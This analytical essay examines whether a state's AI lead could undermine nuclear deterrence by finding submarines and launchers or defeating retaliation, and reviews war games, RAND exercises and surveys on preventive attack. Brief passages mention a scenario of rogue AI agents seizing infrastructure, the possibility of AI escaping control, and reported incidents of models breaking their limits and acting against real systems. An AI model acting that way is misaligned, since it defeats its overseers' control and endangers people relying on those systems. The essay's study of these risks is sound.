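The argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) depends less on unknown inventions. Engineers could already build much of the necessary equipment, but it would cost far too much. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, mostly for engineering work that AI might do. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

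### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile silos are the easiest targets because they do not move. An accurate warhead can destroy one if it arrives before the missile inside is launched. But some nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, which means firing back as soon as their sensors detect an attack. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could shorten the warning time by firing missiles from submarines on low, flat paths. These missiles would cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

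Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces could fail if it missed one submarine.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellite observations of surface wakes. Pimpale also suggests using satellite lasers that reach 200 metres below the surface, and underwater drones that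 could follow each submarine once it is found.

Submarines could counter all of these methods to some extent. Wakes show up only in certain conditions and lasers need clear weather, so a submarine could stay under cloud or dive deeper. Decoys could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where they could sabotage an enemy's sensors. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine could follow. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

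States do not always respond in time when their nuclear forces become vulnerable. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force at once.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges. AI is well suited to finding them, because American satellites probably already collect more data than analysts can examine. AI would not have to locate each truck exactly, since the attacker could bombard the whole area where it might be.

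The defender's best countermeasures are cheap: covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. If the attacker's information about a launcher's location is ten minutes old, a launcher that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large, and the attacker might need four times as many warheads.

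### Blocking the order to retaliate

The attacker might gain time by blocking the order to fire. American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 separate systems, and AI-assisted hacking might disable some of them. Winter-Levy considers such hacking the most plausible way for AI to damage a rival's command system, and also the hardest to assess.

Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon thinks states could also disconnect more of their equipment from outside networks and protect their orders with printed tables of random codes. No computer can break this encryption if the sender and receiver keep the table secret and use each part only once.

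Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that could retaliate automatically if its data indicated that the country's leaders were dead.

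### Stopping the missiles that survive

Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. At that rate, about three got through, and they could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

Suppose that 100 warheads survive the leader's attack and its defences stop each one with a probability of 99 per cent. If the interceptions are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is

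1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of warheads and the quality of the defence.

| Surviving warheads | 99% interception | 99.9% interception | 99.99% interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

The interceptions might not be independent, because one good decoy could fool every interceptor. A defence that stops all 100 warheads 99 per cent of the time and otherwise stops none would still stop 99 per cent of warheads on average. The chance that any get through would be 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the interceptions were independent, but if any got through, all 100 would. The leader could not be sure which kind of defence it had until somebody attacked it.

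Existing defences against long-range missiles are much worse than this. They have less than 30 minutes to find and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

The economics also favour the side firing the missiles. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. AI reverses the advantage in the same illustration by cutting the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold saving, which would make the two equally expensive. The challenger could then add decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

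Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a challenger could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. The leader would have to find those weapons too to be safe.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

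All parts of a disarming attack would have to succeed at almost the same moment. Suppose the leading state has a 90 per cent chance of success against each of four targets: the silos, the submarines, the mobile launchers and the command system. If these chances are independent, it has only a 66 per cent chance of succeeding against all four.

Fearon's main objection is that the leader could never know whether the true figure was 66 per cent or 99 per cent. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no real test is possible. Even trying out malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, however advanced, though Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far.

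Some strategists would settle for less than complete success. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Most academics are sceptical. Glaser, in *The End of MAD*, recounts the Cold War finding that deterrence depends on how many weapons survive on each side, not on which side has more. If AI could reduce the expected retaliation from 300 warheads to five, most governments would still be deterred, but one that feared losing its monopoly on AI might not be. How much damage a government would accept is a political question rather than a technical one.

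### Whether challengers could adapt in time

Because most countermeasures take time, much depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. If the leader had to fill space with interceptors, its rivals would see the launches and could start building decoys. But if its AI got better at analysing data that its satellites already collected, the rivals might notice nothing. Fearon expects delays in building and deploying new weapons, but these would not help the rivals much here, because the leader would already have the missiles. A sudden advance in finding submarines and launchers is therefore more worrying than one in missile defence.

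*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, considers what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The field would make a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. At that speed, the 20 years of safety that Stefanick expects could shrink to two. The scenario is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues say nobody can yet make sound quantitative estimates. A challenger a few months behind in AI could also use it to make its submarines harder to find, so it would be in much less danger than one with no comparable AI.

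### The fear of being disarmed

A challenger that believed in this danger might act on it even if it did not exist. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly argues that superintelligence could affect governments' strategies before anyone builds it.

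In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges that a counterforce strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, because most weapons are then in known places. A frightened challenger would therefore want its nuclear forces on higher alert, with its submarines at sea and its launchers on the road all the time. It might also adopt launch on warning, which leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. An officer who had heard that American AI could disarm the Soviet Union might have believed it.

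A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes could let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority. The risk of an unjustified launch grows with every commander who can launch. In an invented example, if 20 commanders each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of launching by mistake or without good reason, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over a decade. Goldstein and Salib suggest that some countries might build new dead-hand systems, which fire unless somebody regularly enters a code. An enemy could not then prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a technical fault might start a nuclear war.

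These precautions could also frighten the leader, because a rival that disperses its missiles may be protecting them or preparing to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The leader would therefore be safer if its rivals felt secure, even though their weapons would limit what it could do with its AI.

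The most extreme response is to strike before the leader is ready. Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that a state may feel it has to attack first if it thinks its deterrent is about to become useless. A nuclear attack would be close to suicidal, since the leader would have its own second-strike capability. Attacks on the leader's satellites or data centres look more likely, and losing satellites would directly weaken the leader's ability to find mobile launchers. But the leader might mistake an attack on its satellites for the start of a nuclear war. Fearon similarly thinks a planned first strike is unlikely in the short run, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire.

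### Weapons that do not exist yet

Technical assessments are most reliable about known physics and existing weapons. AI will not make seawater transparent to radar, and it cannot predict a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. No known combination of systems could reliably disarm Russia today. It is less certain that smaller or less varied forces would survive. Britain has all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so one breakthrough in finding submarines might be enough to disarm it.

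Nobody can make a similar assessment of weapons that a superintelligence might invent. Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If a state disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, for example, somebody can imagine an AI that brainwashes the officers who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but he thinks it makes little sense to base policy on such unlimited powers. This is a good reason not to panic, but it does not show that a superintelligence could not get around the known defences.

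A leader would be uncertain too. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and doubts that the president would simply believe it. An AI that had been right about everything else might be more persuasive, but it would still have no record of disarming nuclear powers. This caution protects challengers only while people decide whether to strike, because the risk-neutral AI that Bostrom describes might accept odds that no president would.

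## War games and expert estimates

Studying weapons cannot show how people would react, such as whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have found every enemy submarine. In a war game, people play governments in an invented crisis, and the organisers watch what they decide. Experts have also estimated the risk of war over AI, and one institute has asked American national security practitioners what they expect.

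### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Four teams usually take part, representing the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose their moves at the same time and can keep some secret. A team decides which AI research to fund and can take two policy actions of any kind. A facilitator then uses each team's scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and money to work out what happens, often by rolling dice.

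Research moves the teams towards "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In "quite a few" games, the side losing the race attacked the front-runner to stop it from succeeding. The attacker was usually a government acting with its own country's companies. For example, China might learn that Alphabet was close to success and join Tencent in a cyberattack to halt the work or steal it. Some attackers used armed force, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

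Fighting never improved the outcome in the games. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and it gave whoever was left a strong reason to deploy an AI in a hurry. The facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games. They think a government that has fallen behind will probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protects its independence, but they doubt such a treaty would be easy to enforce. In the few games where governments agreed to slow down or build the AI together, at least one team usually cheated.

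Theft was among the most common moves. One side often led in AI research while the other had the stronger cyber forces, so the weaker developer could steal a nearly finished system. The theft sometimes led to further attacks and sometimes to negotiations. In other games nobody responded, and both sides deployed their own AI. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to seize its chip factories. The invasion set American companies back but did not usually decide the race.

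No one can estimate the likelihood of a real war from these results. "Quite a few" is imprecise, and the facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Even an exact count would measure only how often these players attacked under these rules.

Some findings follow partly from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments respond too slowly to AI, but a government in the game gets only two policy actions every two years. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to make an impression on the players. Real progress since then has been surprisingly close to the game's pace.

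The game's ending probably distorts decisions about war more than anything else. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the last turn, and a dice roll then determines whether each system is safe. A player who is about to lose has little reason to hold back, because the game ends before the player has to live with the results of a war. A real government would still have cities to protect afterward. None of the four scores specifically represents nuclear forces, although fear of nuclear retaliation is one of the main reasons to expect restraint.

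In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so they were not typical officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are very concerned about AI catastrophe. Players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. An attack by "China" in the game was therefore often a Western player's idea of what China would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged whether each attack succeeded and wrote up the lessons. They acknowledge that this could have pushed the stories in particular directions.

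The games are better evidence about which options people notice. When players could do anything they liked, many thought of attacking the front-runner. The games can also show when people act differently from how they talk. Many players spoke about the dangers of AI during the game. The facilitators almost always offered the winning team a chance to delay its AI on safety grounds, but no team ever took it.

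In most of these attacks, the front-runner did not yet have a working system, so they resemble an attack by a challenger shortly before the catch-up window opens. The games provide much less evidence about whether a leader would attack once its AI worked, because they had usually ended by then.

### The Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players represent one government. They act as senior members of the US National Security Council, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. They discuss options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

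*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it claims represents AGI. The same participants therefore have to consider losing the race in the first turn and possibly having won it in the second.

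Players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to respond more aggressively, and faster than its normal procedures allow. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

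The players also had to judge technical claims they could not check, such as whether China could finish in a year. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a durable advantage. A real president would need the same ability during a catch-up window and would have less time to build it.

Because no one in the exercise plays China, it cannot show whether a recommendation would lead to war. RAND's key takeaways mention actions "to counter China's AI progress" but no proposal for a military strike. That is mildly reassuring, but six discussions among Americans are a small sample, and "counter" could mean anything from export controls to sabotage. Rich Girven, who has worked on the exercises at RAND, describes them as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. That seems fair if the evidence is used to study how officials argue, not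 to predict how a crisis would end.

Two other reports in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series cover different emergencies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack and take control of robots, drones, and power and water systems. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs, with 119 participants including senior government officials, of an exercise about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. Both scenarios are relevant to how a war might start by mistake, although neither is about attacking a rival's AI programme. A government under attack from a rogue AI could easily blame a rival state.

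### Burdette and Demelash's case that war is unlikely

In work first published in May 2025, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, studied the same pressures without a game. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what this would mean politically, leaving the technical questions aside.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study at some length in a newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

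- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger, even if that rival never attacks. Fear of such demands drives the challenger to war in Fearon's bargaining model.

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If they also think force could prevent this without a general war, Burdette and Demelash write, "they might roll the iron dice". The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

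Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely, which is easy to understand if a government must hold several demanding beliefs before it will attack. If each of the four variables independently has a 40 per cent chance of favouring an attack, the chance that all four do is about 3 per cent.

But the four conditions are probably not independent. A government that expects AGI to transform the balance of power may be more likely to think that conflict is inevitable and that almost any sacrifice is justified. If the first condition has a 40 per cent chance of holding, and the chance of each of the others rises to 70 per cent once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a judgement of "low" depends partly on how much holding one of these beliefs makes a government more likely to hold the others.

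Burdette and Demelash also think the leader is more likely to attack. Their working paper compares the likelihood of preventive wars, while the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of preventive attacks. The difference matters because a state could attack a data centre without starting a war. Applying the four variables to each side suggests why they might be right about the leader.

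| Variable | Challenger trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Possibly total, but still only a forecast | Loss of a lead whose value it has already seen |
| Chance that an attack works | Lower, because the leader's programme is large and may be well defended | Higher, because the leader has better AI and probably a smaller target |
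| Cost of attacking | Retaliation from a state that may soon be much stronger | Retaliation from a weaker state, which could still be nuclear |
| Expected conflict if it waits | Demands that it may be unable to refuse | Rivalry with a state that is roughly its equal |

The challenger has the stronger motive. If it loses the race, it could be at the leader's mercy, whereas a leader that loses its monopoly still has AGI. The leader has better means and does not need to rely on a forecast. The conclusion therefore seems most convincing when the challenger is too weak to retaliate severely. Against a nuclear power, the leader would risk its cities to avoid losing a monopoly, which it could survive. It might also have safer ways to stay ahead, such as spending more on its own AI.

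A leader might still use its AI to quietly sabotage the challenger. That would count as an attack to preserve a monopoly, and it could be fairly likely even if open war were unlikely.

In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, attacks usually come from the side that has fallen behind. This is not strong evidence against Burdette and Demelash, because the game rarely lasts long enough for a leader with a working system to defend its monopoly.

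Burdette and Demelash recommend making an attack less attractive by spreading AI development over many hardened data centres, with enough spare capacity that no single site is critical. This would help protect whichever side did it. But if only the leader did it, the challenger's data centres would be as easy to attack as before, and an attack on the challenger is more likely than one on the leader.

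### Reasons for doubt that could disappear

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, expect states to act against any rival that seems close to dominance. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate does not directly contradict them, because most of the actions the MAIM proposal describes fall short of war. The disagreement is sharper over physical attacks, because Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that a government's intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

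Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief and the fear of nuclear war to hold governments back. They add that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough.

The disbelief would be the first of these restraints to disappear if a rival's AI visibly began an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent for the nuclear risk that a government might then accept.

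The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that a nuclear power will threaten war over a shift in power than that it will attack first. President Kennedy took a serious risk, but he chose a naval blockade over an air strike and left the Soviet Union time to withdraw its missiles. He also had photographs of the missiles. A president who feared a rival's AI might have no comparable evidence, and a blockade cannot stop a computer program from improving.

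Rendall and colleagues also describe ways a war could start even if nobody planned to stop a rival's AI. An AI race would raise tension over Taiwan. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could disagree about who was stronger. If one side had secretly broken into the other's military networks, both might enter a crisis expecting to win.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more reassuring. It argues that AGI on the battlefield would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult, so preventive and pre-emptive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. But this follows only "to the extent that policymakers share these conclusions". Even if the argument is correct, leaders who have not heard it or do not believe it might still go to war.

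### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney is more pessimistic in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, where he gives a more than 50 per cent chance that a state gains a decisive strategic advantage after developing superintelligence alone. He calls the risk of war before that point "significant" but gives no figure.

Two readers disagreed in the comments. One, who had looked into the question earlier that year, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because few of the imagined weapons would reliably remove a rival's ability to retaliate, and also expected governments to be sceptical. The other thought that superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses developing slowly and out of sight, so rivals would find it less alarming than a new missile.

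Delaney's later estimates about MAIM come closer to a forecast of conflict. They imply a 42 per cent chance of serious Chinese sabotage against the American programme. If such sabotage led to war 5 per cent of the time, the resulting chance of war would be about 2 per cent, rising to about 8 per cent if it did so 20 per cent of the time. Delaney could therefore be right that the risk is significant while Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, since even a 2 per cent chance of war between nuclear powers is a serious danger.

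The estimates also suggest that fear could be more common than the danger behind it. Suppose Delaney is right about the 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America built a superintelligence, but the sceptical reader is right that a decisive advantage has at most a 10 per cent chance of following. Then there is at least a 60 per cent chance that China fears an American advantage that never comes. With an even chance of a decisive advantage, the figure is still at least 20 per cent. These figures exclude the possibility that the AI escapes American control, which would give China good reason to be afraid even without an American advantage.

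Delaney gives another reason why a challenger might fear the leader more than it should. A leader with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a war, but winning could still take a lot of resources. The leader might prefer to trade with China and use those resources for its own growth. But China could not rely on this because of the commitment problem.

Delaney's percentages are useful mainly because they help readers see which of his estimates they dispute. A reader who thinks China would ignore superintelligence can lower the 70 per cent figure, and one who thinks China would be too afraid of escalation can lower the 60 per cent chance of sabotage.

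### What American practitioners expect

Most of these arguments rely on guesses about what officials believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of some of these officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it from 30 April to 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87 per cent were current or former members of the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

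Fifty-four per cent of respondents thought that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. A respondent could agree with this while thinking war very unlikely, and the statement concerned AI in general, not an attack on an AI programme or a state with a monopoly on AGI. A random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but this sample was not random because the institute sought out people with relevant expertise. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the respondents had probably thought more about AI than most officials have.

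Their other answers weaken the idea that governments will dismiss advanced AI as science fiction. About 63 per cent expected systems resembling AGI by 2032, and 80 per cent by 2035. They expected systems resembling superintelligence about five years after that. With a five-year gap, power might shift slowly enough for governments to bargain, but officials who plan for that gap could be badly surprised by an intelligence explosion that takes months.

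The respondents seem to worry more about losing control of events than about a deliberate preventive attack. They ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the greatest military risk. On nuclear weapons, they most feared an accident. Burdette and Demelash's four variables explain why leaders might choose to attack, so they are less helpful for understanding accidents.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent. Among those who estimated the risk of catastrophe and also stated what level they found acceptable, 61 per cent rated the risk at or above that level.

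These opinions may already be out of date. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI and others disclosed incidents in which advanced models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real systems. The survey also covers only the American side, and a challenger's decision to attack would depend at least as much on Chinese officials.

### Disagreements about facts and about beliefs

Some of these disagreements are about facts that don't depend on what anyone believes beforehand, such as whether a lone superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, whether an attack could set an AI programme back by six months, and whether a small lead would grow into a large one. Engineers can narrow these questions by studying submarines, data centres and the pace of AI research, but nobody can settle them completely before such a system exists.

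Other disagreements are about what leaders will believe. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence until the evidence is obvious, while Delaney thinks China will probably see the danger in time. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion also depends on whether leaders think they can use force without starting a general war. Surveys and war games can help answer these questions in a way that better engineering would not.

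Whether the leading state would abuse its advantage does not fit in either group yet, because it depends on decisions a future government has yet to make and perhaps on who wins an election.

In the short run, the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on the facts, since even a mistaken fear can lead to an attack. Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for government advisers, because persuading leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make a preventive attack more likely, while saying nothing may leave them unprepared for such AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who are complacent about AI's power would also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

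"Two Moonshots" suggests that the dilemma is less stark than this, because leaders' choices depend on what kind of power they expect AI to have. Among players who took AGI seriously, those who thought mainly about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress, while those who thought mainly about the danger to humanity wanted an understanding with China. American practitioners appear to hold both views, but not equally. In the institute's survey, 72 per cent placed misuse of AI by adversaries among the top threats to national security, and 39 per cent included the gradual loss of human control.
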